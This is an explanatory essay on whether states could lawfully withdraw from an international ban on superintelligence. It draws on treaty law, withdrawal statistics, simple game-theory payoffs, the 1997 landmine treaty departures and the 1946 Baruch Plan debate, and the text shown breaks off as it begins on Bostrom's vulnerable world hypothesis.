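# Whether states could leave an AI ban: withdrawal rights, leakage and coercion

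## What a withdrawal clause does, and why an AI ban makes it a dilemma

An international ban on superintelligence would be a treaty in which states promise not to build, or let anyone under their jurisdiction build, AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. A ban authority would have to run and enforce the treaty. It might be a new international agency or just a group of leading states acting together. The treaty would need a withdrawal clause, the article that settles whether a member may leave, for what reasons and with how much warning. The notice period is the time between a state's announcement that it will leave and the day its obligations end.

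In most treaties, the withdrawal clause matters little. A country that quits a trade agreement gives up its benefits, and the remaining members go on trading with one another. A departure would do more damage to a ban on superintelligence, because the country that left might build the technology the treaty exists to prevent. If the treaty allows withdrawal, a state that wants superintelligence can leave lawfully, using the kind of clause North Korea invoked to leave the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) in 2003. If the treaty forbids withdrawal, someone has to keep unwilling members in, and stopping a government determined to leave ultimately requires force or the threat of it.

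### How a state leaves a treaty

The NPT, which opened for signature in 1968, is the closest precedent for a near-universal ban on acquiring a dangerous technology. Its non-nuclear members commit not to make or acquire nuclear weapons, and they accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency. Article X of the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*, from the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), lets a party withdraw if it judges that "extraordinary events" connected with the treaty's subject matter have endangered its supreme interests. The party must give all other parties and the UN Security Council three months' notice, including a statement of those events.

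Under this wording, the leaving state judges its own reasons. It may withdraw "if it decides" that the events qualify, and its notice need only describe what it regards as a danger to its interests. The Security Council receives the notice, but Article X gives neither the Council nor the other parties a vote on whether the reasons are good enough. The events must relate to the treaty's subject matter, so a government could hardly cite a dispute over fishing rights, but Article X names no court or committee to enforce that limit. The lecture notes of Nuclear Policy 101 (2021) also interpret the article permissively, as allowing non-nuclear states that felt threatened to leave and acquire nuclear weapons of their own.

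If drafters copied these words into an AI ban, states could leave most easily when the ban was under most strain. A government that suspected a rival of hiding a large training project could cite that suspicion as its extraordinary event without having to prove it to anyone.

The *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, a 1969 agreement on how treaties work, supplies default rules for matters a treaty's own text does not settle. Under Article 54, a state may withdraw as the treaty's own provisions allow, or at any time if all the parties consent. A ban with no exit clause would fall under Article 56, which forbids withdrawal unless the parties meant to permit it or the nature of the treaty implies such a right. A state that leaves on either ground must give at least twelve months' notice.

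Saying nothing about withdrawal in the treaty would therefore be a poor choice for drafters who want certainty. A government that wanted to leave would cite the NPT and argue that arms-control agreements by their nature allow exit, and the other members would reply that a permanent ban by its nature does not. Under Articles 65 and 66 the two sides would then seek a peaceful settlement, and if they had none after twelve months, either could start conciliation. Whether a year of argument is harmless depends on the leaver's breakout time, which is the time a state needs to reach the forbidden capability once it starts.

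Drafters can also forbid withdrawal outright, but Article 62 would still allow a state to plead a fundamental change of circumstances. The conditions are strict: the parties must not have foreseen the change, the old circumstances must have been an essential basis of their consent, and the change must radically transform the obligations still to be performed. A government might plead that researchers had since learned to make superintelligence safe. That plea would probably fail if the treaty mentioned the possibility, since the parties would have foreseen it.

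Once a withdrawal takes effect, Article 70 releases the state from any further duty to perform the treaty, but not from obligations that arose earlier. Until then, the state remains bound and may revoke its notice under Article 68, so a government can announce a withdrawal as a bargaining move. The treaty's own terms take precedence over Articles 54 and 70, so drafters can require a state to give up the means of doing what the treaty forbids before it may leave.

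A state that has left a treaty is a non-party, like a state that never joined. Under Article 34 a treaty creates no obligations for a non-party without its consent, and Article 35 requires that consent to be express and in writing. But Article 38 allows a treaty rule to bind non-parties as customary international law, and Article 43 keeps a state that withdraws under any duty it would owe independently of the treaty. If nearly all governments came to treat building superintelligence as unlawful for everybody, a state would gain little legally by withdrawing. A ban could hardly start out with that status, though, and its founders could not compel reluctant states to sign, because Article 52 makes a treaty void if it was obtained by threatening or using force in violation of the principles of the UN Charter.

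### The dilemma in four premises

The argument that an AI ban cannot get its withdrawal clause right rests on four premises.

1. One developer of superintelligence, anywhere, is enough to defeat the ban.
2. A lawful exit lets a determined state become that developer.
3. Without a lawful exit, only force or the threat of it can hold a determined state.
4. A standing power to use force tends to widen.

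If premises 1 and 2 are true, a ban with an exit is leaky, meaning that a state can escape it by leaving or never joining. If premises 3 and 4 are true, a ban without an exit is coercive, meaning that it holds unwilling states by force or the threat of force. Under the same premises, the ban's authority will gradually claim the right to force more states and people, on weaker evidence and by harsher means. The outcome of this drift toward coercion that critics fear most is stable totalitarianism, a regime of total control that could last indefinitely.

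Premise 1 distinguishes AI from nuclear weapons. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the NPT. India and Pakistan have tested nuclear weapons, and Israel neither confirms nor denies having them, but the treaty has about 190 members and most of them still keep to it. Each additional nuclear state makes the world more dangerous without making everyone else's restraint pointless. Superintelligence might be different in kind. A single system could do irreparable harm far beyond its makers' borders if it escaped their control, or give one government lasting dominance over the others if it obeyed them. Anyone who doubts both possibilities has little reason to accept premise 1 in this direct form.

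It can also come true more slowly, when one developer goes ahead and the rest give up their restraint in response. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* describes a joint statement by more than 1,200 employees of the companies that build the most advanced models. They say that every company and every country faces pressure not to slow down on its own. The signatories did not ask for a pause, and one of them, Danny Sawyer of Google, called deliberate pacing extremely difficult and possibly more harmful than helpful. The statement is therefore good evidence that developers feel pressure from their rivals, but it does not suggest that the signatories would support a ban.

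Treaty law would make this slower unravelling easy. Under Article 60 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, if a treaty is of a kind where a serious breach by one party "radically changes the position of every party", any other party may respond to such a breach by suspending the treaty for itself. An AI ban would almost certainly be a treaty of this kind, so a serious breach by one state would allow all the others to start building too.

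Premise 2 requires a state that is able as well as "determined", since one without advanced chips or the people to use them could leave tomorrow and build nothing. It also assumes that the state could finish before anyone stopped it, and no legal text can settle how long that would take. Lawful withdrawal still matters, because the other members cannot accuse a state of breaking its promise if it gave proper notice and waited out the notice period. Any response by force would also face the duty, recalled in the NPT's preamble in UNODA's text, that states have under the UN Charter not to use or threaten force against one another's territory or independence.

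Premise 3 is true almost by definition for a government that would put up with any sanction, but the number of such governments is open to dispute. Trade penalties, a cut-off of chip supplies and rewards for staying might keep all the others in the ban without force. A rule against withdrawal adds less to these measures than it may seem to, because it makes leaving unlawful but still physically possible. Under Article 60, an unauthorized repudiation is a material breach, and the other parties' remedy is to suspend or end the treaty, which is of little use to states whose aim is to keep the ban in force.

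Premise 4 is a generalization about institutions and does not follow from the definition of a ban. An authority could in principle keep to its founders' limits for decades. Support for the premise has to come from the history of comparable powers and from what the authority would need to do as the technology changed. It is the hardest of the four premises to test in advance.

There are three main answers to the dilemma. Defenders of a free right to leave deny premise 2. They expect few states to use the right, and they rely on the notice period to give the others time to respond before a leaver has built anything. Supporters of conditional exit also deny premise 2, arguing that a state that has surrendered its AI chips is in no position to become the developer. The MIRI draft, a model agreement that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's Technical Governance Team published in November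 2025, takes this approach. Those who would forbid withdrawal accept premises 1 to 3. They either deny premise 4, trusting rules and oversight to confine the authority's force, or accept the widening as a lesser evil than superintelligence.

Two further positions reject the choice itself. Opponents of any ban, who warn that enforcing one would take a police state, can accept all four premises. They reject the unstated assumption that a ban is worth having under those conditions. Advocates of deterrence without a treaty deny premise 2 because, in their view, credible threats of sabotage from rivals would keep a state from finishing the work even if it had no legal obligations. They also hope to avoid premise 4, since the threats would come from rival states watching one another rather than from a single authority.

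### Four leaks, of which the clause governs one

Withdrawal is one of four ways a state could end up building superintelligence despite a ban, and the four need different remedies.

A state makes a lawful exit when it gives notice, waits until its obligations end and then builds. It commits open breach when it builds in plain view while the treaty still binds it. It commits secret breach when it conceals that conduct, as Libya did when it ran a clandestine weapons programme as a member of the NPT, and as Iraq did when it violated its safeguards obligations. A state may also never join, as India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the NPT, and then the treaty does not bind it.

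A withdrawal clause governs only lawful exit. Whatever the clause permits, inspectors and intelligence services still have to detect secret breaches. If a state breaches the ban openly, the response depends on what the other members are willing to do. Members have the weakest legal basis for enforcing the ban against a state that never joined, because under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty creates no obligations for a non-member without its consent.

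States can disagree about whether a country has left a treaty or is breaching it. If its withdrawal was invalid, the country is still a member and its weapons violate the treaty. Governments have never settled this question for North Korea, which some lists still include as a party to the NPT.

The clause governs one leak, but its wording can affect the other three. A government that knows it can never leave has a reason not to join, so a strict clause may increase the number of non-parties. It may also push a member that has changed its mind to break the ban in secret. A permissive clause eases both pressures, but it also allows a member to do the forbidden work in secret, announce its withdrawal when the work is nearly complete, and wait out a notice period that no longer protects anyone. The length of the notice period therefore matters little unless inspections can show how far along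 a state is when it gives notice.

### Where things stand in December 2026

No international ban on superintelligence exists, and the two leading AI powers are discussing much smaller measures. Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington on 23–25 September 2026 produced a US-China Super Intelligence Dialogue, for exchanging views on the technology's risks and benefits, and an agreement to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* (2026), an opinion article in The Tribune, objected that the two governments share no definition of an AI incident, so neither knows when to use the channel. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, suggested that these limited results may already be close to the most the relationship can accommodate, VOA reported.

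The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, on the margins of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision that uses AI, but according to VOA no written statement from the talks included the agreement. On 20 November President Trump announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on the technology, but he gave no details of their content or timing, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). The day before, he had told the summit that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" superintelligence, according to Anews' *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (2026). That position allows for guardrails between two governments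 but is hard to reconcile with a treaty that creates a ban authority. The presidents are due to meet next in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

Other governments have gone further in public statements. On 21 September, 22 political leaders from 20 countries and the European Union issued *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which Finland's president published. They asked companies for mandatory testing before deployment, and UN member states to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states "when capability thresholds are crossed". The call does not propose a ban. It is also not binding, and the United States, China, Britain and France were not among the first signatories, as Hindustan Times' *World leaders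 call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) reported.

In November, a UN summit in Barbados ended with an appeal to member states to begin discussing a shared framework for managing AI risks (dpa-AFX, *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*). The UN's record on autonomous weapons, a narrower subject, gives little reason to expect quick progress. UN discussions of these weapons go back to 2013, and efforts to negotiate a binding treaty on them recently suffered a setback, which Goldberg discusses with Renata Dwan of the UN Foundation in *The Evolution of AI Diplomacy at the UN*.

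The proposals that come closest to a ban are domestic. On 23 September, US lawmakers unveiled a bill that would permanently prohibit superintelligence and create a federal department to police the industry (Barrett, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, 2026). Senator Bernie Sanders repeated the demand on the Senate floor on 2 December (Mint, *Bernie Sanders Declares AI A National Emergency On U.S. Senate Floor*, 2026). Such a law would leave developers abroad free to continue, and a later Congress could repeal it without notifying other countries.

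## The case for letting states leave

No government has yet had to decide whether to sign an AI ban, but when one does, its lawyers will ask how it could later withdraw. Supporters of letting states leave expect more governments to sign, and to promise more, if they know they can withdraw. They also expect the authority running the ban to behave better if its members can leave.

### Why governments sign more when they can leave

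The legal scholar Laurence Helfer (2005), in *Exiting Treaties*, compares a withdrawal clause to an insurance policy. Governments negotiate without knowing how a treaty will turn out. Other things being equal, more of them will ratify it if they can withdraw when the benefits disappoint them, and they may also accept deeper commitments.

A government joining an AI ban would face unusually large uncertainty. It would give up economic and military gains of unknown size, for an indefinite period, because of a danger that experts still argue about. Researchers might later find a way to make superintelligence safe, or a rival might turn out to be cheating. A government that saw no way to leave would have good reason to refuse to sign, or to sign only after weakening the inspections.

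Most treaties offer this insurance. In *Escape clauses and withdrawal clauses* (2016), the political scientist Barbara Koremenos found withdrawal provisions in 70 per cent of a sample of international agreements. Only 13, about 6 per cent, had no withdrawal provision, no end date and no escape clause (which lets a state temporarily suspend its obligations without leaving).

Security treaties are less likely than others to include an exit clause. *Exit, No Exit* (Koremenos and Nau, 2010), as summarized in Helfer's *Flexibility in International Agreements*, examined a random sample of 142 treaties. About 60 per cent had an exit clause, but more than half of the security agreements had none. Most of the treaties were between two states, and Helfer suspects that exit clauses are more common in treaties with more parties. Where a treaty required notice, the period was most often twelve or six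 months, and it tended to be longer where members had a strong incentive to cheat. Members of an AI ban would have such an incentive, so past practice favours a notice period much longer than the three months in Article X of the NPT.

Few governments use these clauses. Helfer counted 1,547 withdrawals from multilateral treaties between 1945 and 2004, against 32,021 ratifications. Of the 5,416 multilateral treaties that states concluded after 1945, only 191, or 3.5 per cent, had ever lost a member this way. Some of the withdrawals were from obsolete agreements or from old conventions that the state was replacing with a revised version. Still, states have withdrawn from a treaty once every ten days on average since 1975, and the risk grows as a treaty ages. Among treaties from the first five years after the Second World War, 14 per cent had lost at least one member. An AI ban might have to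 last at least as long as those treaties.

A newer count, in *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2026), covers international organizations, meaning treaty-based bodies with a secretariat and regular meetings. It lists 387 withdrawals between 1914 and 2022, or three or four a year across all countries and organizations. Withdrawals have not increased recently, and about half of the states that left later came back. The states that left had often moved away from the other members' preferences or were losing power relative to them. Strict enforcement did not make withdrawal more likely, which is encouraging for a ban that would depend on inspections.

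The United States may be becoming an exception. In January 2026 it announced plans to leave 66 international bodies, a list that von Borzyskowski and Vabulas call unprecedented. Only a handful of the 66 are formal intergovernmental organizations it belongs to. It is staying in the bodies where it has the most power, such as the UN, with its Security Council veto, and the World Bank, with the largest vote. A ban authority that wanted to keep the United States might have to offer it similar power.

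Even a lawful withdrawal has consequences for the state that leaves. Schmidt's *Damaged Relations* argues from a dataset of all treaties registered with the UN that withdrawal damages relations with the other members, who then ratify fewer agreements with the state that left. A required delay can also limit the effect of a withdrawal. President Trump announced in June 2017 that the United States would leave the Paris climate agreement, but the agreement's exit rules kept the country in until November 2020, and President Biden brought it back after 107 days. The delay kept the absence short only because voters changed the government in the meantime, and the United States left again after Trump returned to office in 2025.

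Defenders of withdrawal rights can also argue that denying states a right to leave often fails to keep them in. Helfer lists states that left organizations whose founding treaties gave them no right to withdraw: Indonesia left the UN in 1965, and the Soviet Union and eight allies left the World Health Organization in the 1950s. All of them returned within a few years, and the organizations agreed to treat the absence as a pause in participation. After three Soviet allies had quit UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, the United States successfully proposed an amendment that gave its members a right to withdraw. This is good evidence that a missing exit clause does not stop a determined government. It is weaker evidence that members of an AI ban could be as patient, because a few years' absence from a ban could do irreversible harm, unlike an absence from UNESCO.

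An open exit can also make each state's membership less valuable, because members who fear that their partners will quit have less reason to invest in the treaty, as Helfer points out. In an AI ban, that investment would include dismantling data centres and letting teams of researchers disperse. If a rival could leave on a few months' notice, a prudent government would keep its data centres and researchers in reserve, which would keep its own breakout time short. Helfer observes that a strict clause instead weeds out states that are less serious about complying. That helps a treaty that can manage without them, but an AI ban would need even half-hearted states if they had the chips to build superintelligence.

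### Exit as a check on the authority

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman argued that people in an organization that is getting worse can leave, which he called exit, or complain and try to change it, which he called voice. Managers have more reason to heed a complaint from someone who could leave. By the same logic, if states could leave, a ban authority would have to consider which members it might lose before it searched private homes for chips or outlawed much smaller computers than its founders had agreed on. If this restrains the authority, it weakens the premise that a standing power to use force tends to widen.

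James Buchanan and Roger Faith applied a similar idea to taxation in *Secession and the Limits of Taxation* (1987). In their model, a ruling group can tax everyone else for its own benefit, but the people it exploits can secede and provide their own public services. The threat of secession therefore limits how much the group can tax them.

Suppose a country has 100 people, each with an income of 100, and 60 of them rule the other 40. Defence costs 1,000 however many people it protects, so an equal share would be 10 each. If the 40 seceded, they would have to pay 25 each for their own defence (1,000 ÷ 40). The rulers can therefore charge them up to 25 each, which covers the whole defence bill, but charging more would drive them out. If secession were impossible, the rulers could take all 100 from each of the 40, raising 4,000 and leaving 3,000 to share out after defence.

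Now suppose that leaving also costs each seceder 15, for instance because the rulers close the border to their goods. The ceiling rises from 25 to 40. The rulers collect 1,600, pay for defence and keep 600. Rota-Graziosi (2006), in *The Theory of 'Internal Exit'*, corrected Buchanan and Faith's original model, which had overlooked how separation affects markets and therefore private incomes. If secession shrinks the seceders' market and lowers their earnings, the rulers can charge them more before they choose to leave.

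In an AI ban, the tax corresponds to the burdens of membership, such as intrusive inspections and forgone uses of AI. A member stays as long as those burdens are less harmful to it than leaving would be. Trade penalties on leavers would make members less likely to leave, but they would also let the authority impose more on those that stayed, just as the closed border raised the ceiling on the tax from 25 to 40. A legal right to leave therefore provides little protection against an overbearing authority if leaving would be ruinous.

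The protection would also be uneven. The authority would worry about losing a state with advanced chips but might hardly notice losing one without them, so the weakest members would have the least influence over its conduct. Hirschman himself warned that when members can leave, there can be less pressure for reform from within. His example was the Nigerian railways, which stayed bad despite competition from lorries because the customers who might have complained most effectively switched to road transport and the state covered the railways' losses. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas find a similar pattern among states: those that leave are often outliers, and the remaining members may be more unified. If the governments most worried about coercion left the ban first, the authority would have fewer critics inside it and might expand its powers faster.

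### What a threat to leave can buy

The threat to leave works just as well against a reasonable authority as against an overbearing one. In 2018 President Trump threatened to leave the Universal Postal Union, which sets the terms on which countries deliver one another's mail. As von Borzyskowski and Vabulas recount, he won lower costs for the United States and cancelled the withdrawal before the waiting period ran out. Good Authority's *Brexit isn't all that special. Here's why nations leave international organizations* lists such successes as one reason states rarely leave, since the threat often gets them what they want.

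Economists call this a hold-up problem, and it is worse when everyone depends on each member. Suppose six states are capable of building superintelligence and each values the ban at 100. If one departure would destroy the ban, a state threatening to leave could in principle extract up to 500 from the other five. Each of the others could then make the same threat. In a trade agreement where the other five would each lose only 5 if a state left, that state could extract at most 25. Paying the state money would do the least harm. It might instead demand fewer inspections or an exemption for a military laboratory, and such concessions would keep every state in the ban but weaken it.

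A threat to leave works only if the other members believe it. A government that feared superintelligence as much as its partners did would lose by leaving, so they could refuse its demands. By one of von Borzyskowski and Vabulas's counts, about 90 per cent of threats to leave international organizations are not carried out. But that doesn't mean 90 per cent of threats fail, because the count includes cases like the United States' threat to leave the Universal Postal Union, which it dropped after getting its way.

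If the ban forbade withdrawal, a state could still press for changes by threatening to break it, but would take a greater risk in doing so. Helfer notes that openly violating a treaty to force a change in its terms is likely to harm a state more than threatening to withdraw, because a violation can trigger sanctions. How much this matters depends on whether the other members would impose sanctions on a major power.

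### When one departure is enough

Most treaties survive the loss of a member. In *When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?*, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2024) doubt that withdrawals generally end organizations, because on average no single member is critical. The economist Scott Barrett's work helps explain why an AI ban might be an exception.

Barrett, who studies environmental treaties, starts from the fact that no world government can hold states to their promises. He calls an agreement self-enforcing if no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining. He develops the idea at length in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003).

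In a simplified version with ten states, cutting pollution costs a state 5 and gives every state, itself included, a benefit of 2. If all ten cut, each ends up with 20 − 5 = 15. A state that leaves saves 5 and loses only 2, so it ends up with 18. Members therefore keep leaving until three remain, with 6 − 5 = 1 each. If one of those three left, the other two would lose by cutting (4 − 5 = −1) and would stop, so the state that left would end up with 0 instead of 1. The small treaty still helps, because each of the seven outsiders gets 6.

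A weakest-link good is different because everyone's benefit depends on the state that does least. Barrett's standard example in *Why Cooperate?* (2007) is smallpox eradication, because a single country where the disease survived could have reinfected the rest. If one developer of superintelligence anywhere is enough to defeat an AI ban, the ban is a weakest-link good too. Suppose each state still loses 5 by holding back, but the benefit of 20 comes only if all ten hold back.

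| Payoff | Pollution treaty | Weakest-link ban |
|---|---|---|
| Each state, if all ten hold back | 15 | 15 |
| A state that leaves alone | 18 | 0 |
| Each of the other nine, if they still hold back | 13 | −5 |

So far, the comparison supports letting states leave. A state that leaves the pollution treaty still benefits from everyone else's restraint, but one that leaves the weakest-link ban destroys the protection it valued. If all ten governments saw the danger the same way, none would want to leave, and a right to do so would do little harm.

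But if one government expects to control superintelligence and values the result at 20, it will leave, because 20 is more than 15, and each of the other nine will drop from 15 to −5. Whether the ban holds then depends on the capable state most tempted to leave, however content the others are. The participation argument is also much weaker here. Going from seven members to nine gives every state another 4 in benefits in the pollution treaty, but nothing in the weakest-link ban if the tenth state builds superintelligence.

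Helfer's totals amount to about one withdrawal for every 21 ratifications, or 4.8 per cent. If each of six capable states had that chance of leaving an AI ban, independently of the others, the chance that at least one would leave is 1 − 0.952⁶, or about 26 per cent. This estimate is crude, because Helfer's total includes trivial exits and because a government quitting an AI ban would face far more pressure, and have far more to gain, than one dropping an obsolete labour convention. But a rate of withdrawal that hardly affects an ordinary treaty could cause an AI ban to collapse.

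None of this proves that the ban should forbid withdrawal. A "no exit" clause doesn't change the numbers in the table unless somebody enforces it. Barrett's own approach is to change what states gain by staying. He attributes much of the success of the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that phased out ozone-destroying chemicals, to its restrictions on trade with non-parties.

Drafters could also change the consequences of leaving. By default, a multilateral treaty stays in force for the remaining members when one leaves, but *Terminating Treaties* (Helfer 2012) gives the example of the Convention on the Political Rights of Women, which lapses if withdrawals leave it with fewer than six parties. If an AI ban lapsed for everyone as soon as a capable state left, that state would gain no advantage from its rivals' restraint, but its departure would start a race to build the banned AI.

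The weakest-link premise may be too strong. If a lone developer with no close rivals would work more slowly and carefully, a ban that kept five of six states would still be worth having, and the case for flexibility would regain some strength.

### The mine ban after five departures

Five states have recently used the open exit in the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel landmines. Article 20 lets a member leave on six months' notice and, as Helfer notes, requires "a full explanation of the reasons". Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left on 27 December 2025, Finland on 10 January 2026 and Poland on 20 February. All five are NATO members that border Russia or its ally Belarus, and all cited the growing military threat from Russia, which never joined the treaty and has used mines extensively in Ukraine.

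About 160 states remained, including Norway, which also borders Russia. The departures look more like a response to a shared grievance than a chain reaction.

The episode gives some support to the participation argument. Finland and Poland hesitated for more than a decade before they became full members in 2012, and the right to withdraw may have helped persuade them, though nobody can show that it did. Finland destroyed about a million stockpiled mines after it joined, and Poland destroyed about as many, but mostly before it ratified the treaty. The episode hardly tests whether exit works as a check on abuse, because the five governments were not complaining that anyone had abused the treaty's powers.

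For an AI ban, the reason five law-abiding democracies left the landmine treaty matters more than the number of members that stayed. They left because a neighbour outside the treaty was using mines. The treaty is still worth a great deal with 160 members, because a country that lays no mines spares its own farmers and children, whatever those five do. But if capable members left an AI ban because a non-party was building superintelligence, it would matter little that the other 160 stayed.

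Ukraine could not withdraw as they did because it was at war. Under Article 20, if a state is at war when its notice period ends, its withdrawal does not take effect until the war is over. In July 2025 Ukraine instead told the UN that it was suspending the treaty. Several other members objected that the treaty has no provision for suspension. The wartime rule kept Ukraine formally in the treaty but did not keep its government complying with the ban.

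## The case for forbidding withdrawal

The landmine treaty has survived losing members, but supporters of forbidding withdrawal doubt that an AI ban could. They argue that if one developer of superintelligence can defeat the ban, a right to withdraw would let any member endanger everyone else at a few months' notice.

### Why a right to leave might defeat the treaty

Most of the people endangered by a state's withdrawal from an AI ban would live in other countries and would have had no say in the decision. That weakens the usual argument for a right to leave, which is that it seems fair because the state that uses it bears much of the harm. Similarly, national law doesn't let a householder opt out of the rules on storing explosives by giving notice, because an explosion could hurt the neighbours.

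The low rate of withdrawal from ordinary treaties may also be a poor guide to the risk of allowing withdrawal from an AI ban. States leave those treaties for many reasons, but the state most tempted to leave the ban might be one whose researchers had just found a quicker route to superintelligence. Its departure would also do the most harm, so a right to withdraw could be dangerous even if states very rarely used it.

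Forbidding withdrawal could even help governments that want to stay in the treaty. Generals and technology companies would keep urging them to leave. If the treaty allows withdrawal, ministers have to win that argument every year, because losing it once is enough for the country to leave. If the treaty forbids withdrawal, ministers can reply that leaving would break the law.

All this assumes that a prohibition would change what governments do. The American negotiators who proposed international control of nuclear technology in 1946 did not trust a prohibition alone to do that.

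### The Baruch Plan

On 14 June 1946 Bernard Baruch, a financier who represented the United States on the new UN Atomic Energy Commission, proposed putting the dangerous parts of nuclear technology under international ownership or management. Only the United States had atomic bombs at the time. In his speech (Atomic Archive, *The Baruch Plan*, 1946), he said nobody would trust a treaty that merely outlawed the bomb, and he called for "an international law with teeth in it".

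Baruch's plan would have created an International Atomic Development Authority to control the world's uranium and thorium, run every plant that made dangerous quantities of bomb material, and own what those plants produced. Only the Authority could have done research on atomic explosives. Countries could have done safer work, such as operating research reactors, under its licence. Baruch expected this monopoly to make inspection easier, because any dangerous plant outside the Authority's hands would be a warning in itself, and inspectors would not have to judge whether its purpose was peaceful.

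He listed five offences:

- possessing or using a bomb illegally
- possessing or separating bomb material illegally
- seizing a plant that belonged to the Authority or held its licence
- wilfully interfering with the Authority's work
- running a dangerous project without a licence or against its terms

The treaty would fix the penalties in advance. Governments could make them as severe as they liked, but the penalties had to be as immediate and certain as possible. Baruch added that the UN could punish individuals, as the Allies were then doing at Nuremberg.

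Baruch's list of offences comes close to ruling out withdrawal, though he said nothing about it directly. He wanted to spread the Authority's plants around the world, an idea from the earlier Acheson-Lilienthal report. A government that wanted to leave and build bombs quickly would therefore have had to take over the plants on its own soil, which was the third offence on the list.

Baruch's case for making punishment certain depended on timing. He estimated that another country might need several years to make a bomb from scratch. Once the Authority had built plants in several countries, a government that seized one might need only 12 months, or much less if it had prepared in secret. International ownership would have shortened the breakout time, so punishment would have had to be fast. An AI ban would not require building such plants, but large data centres for ordinary AI could give a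 government that withdrew a similar head start.

Fast punishment was impossible under the UN Charter, because any of the five permanent members of the Security Council could veto it. "There must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements", Baruch said, though he limited this demand to atomic energy. He put the same principle into draft recommendations on 5 December, which the Soviet delegate Andrei Gromyko cabled to Moscow. *Telegram, Gromyko to Cde. Dekanozov* (Gromyko, 1946) reports that the draft treated violations as international crimes and required the permanent members to agree not to use the veto to protect a violator. The draft also gave the Authority powers flexible enough to deal with new discoveries. A Mexican amendment, recorded by the United Nations (1946), went further and would have denied every government a veto over the Authority's performance of its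 duties.

Most of the Commission's members liked the plan. A secret cable from the Australian Delegation, United Nations (1946), reported supportive speeches by Canada, Britain, China, Brazil and Mexico in the first days of debate. Time's *Faces to the Sun* reported that some delegates privately thought the veto clause "unrealistic". On 30 December the Commission adopted its report by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, according to Kihss (1946) in the New York Herald Tribune. The plan went no further because the Soviet Union could veto it in the Security Council.

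### Gromyko's reply

Gromyko had presented a rival draft on 19 June, five days after Baruch's speech. Its signatories would promise never to make or use atomic weapons, to destroy existing stocks within three months and to pass laws within six months to punish violators. The agreement would last indefinitely, according to the N.Z. Press Association's *Russian Views on Atomic Energy*. The draft had no withdrawal clause either, and under one article the agreement would bind every state, UN member or not.

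Both sides proposed a permanent ban and neither plan let states withdraw, but they disagreed about what would make the ban permanent. Baruch relied on international ownership and certain punishment. According to the N.Z. Press Association's *Atomic Energy Control*, Gromyko said in July that his plan presupposed Security Council sanctions, and that no inspection could guarantee peace without cooperation among nations. The Dutch delegate Eelco van Kleffens was unimpressed. He pointed out, according to another press report, *Soviet's Proposal*, that some thirty countries had signed the 1925 protocol against gas and germ warfare, yet all the major states went on researching these weapons and held large stocks of them.

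In a speech on 14 February 1947, Gromyko explained some of his reasons for rejecting Baruch's plan (UN Security Council, *Security Council Official Records*, 1947). He complained first that the plan was one-sided, because the United States would keep making bombs until a complete control system was in place, which might take years, and could meanwhile use them to pressure other countries. Baruch had indeed made the end of American production conditional on an effective system, and each side was asking the other to go first.

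Gromyko's other main objection in that speech was to losing the veto. He accepted that the world must punish violators, and even that inspectors could take some decisions by majority vote. But he insisted that sanctions needed the agreement of all five permanent members, as the Charter required. He said that dropping that rule meant assuming from the start that the great powers might be the violators.

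Baruch's rule was meant to stop a great power from vetoing its own punishment, because with such a veto the ban would not bind the states most able to break it. But the Soviet Union's fear of giving up its veto was also reasonable. *The Failure of the U.N. Atomic Energy Commission*, an early scholarly analysis, describes the veto as a reassurance to Moscow against a Security Council majority that was usually hostile. Without the veto, Moscow would have had to trust its rivals to decide when it had broken the rules.

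Gromyko attacked the plan at greater length in the Security Council on 5 March, arguing that international ownership of nuclear plants would interfere with countries' sovereignty.

The University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, a collection of Soviet papers, notes in its introduction that Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, did not necessarily think an agreement possible or desirable. Still, a cable from Molotov (1946) to Stalin during parallel talks on arms reduction hints at some flexibility. Molotov saw no need to write a veto into the arms convention itself, because it would contain only articles the Soviet Union had already accepted. Moscow could apparently imagine binding itself in advance to known rules, but it would not let other governments decide on sanctions against it.

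An AI ban that began while one country was ahead would face the same obstacle. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of the literature, cites Boudreaux's argument that rivals will not see a plan as fair if it locks in one nation's technological lead. A ban that stopped all the leading developers on the same day would partly answer that complaint. But the leader would keep its trained researchers and unpublished methods, just as the United States in 1946 would have kept its knowledge of how to build a bomb.

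Baruch's scheme also relied on plants that inspectors could find. *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025), a paper on AI and international law, objects that atomic bombs are expensive to build and difficult to hide, while AI weapons will probably be neither. This objection is weaker for superintelligence if building it takes huge data centres, but would become much stronger if better methods let a developer build it on a few ordinary machines.

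### Bostrom's argument for power over every state

Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) makes a more general case for preventing states from leaving. It compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it.

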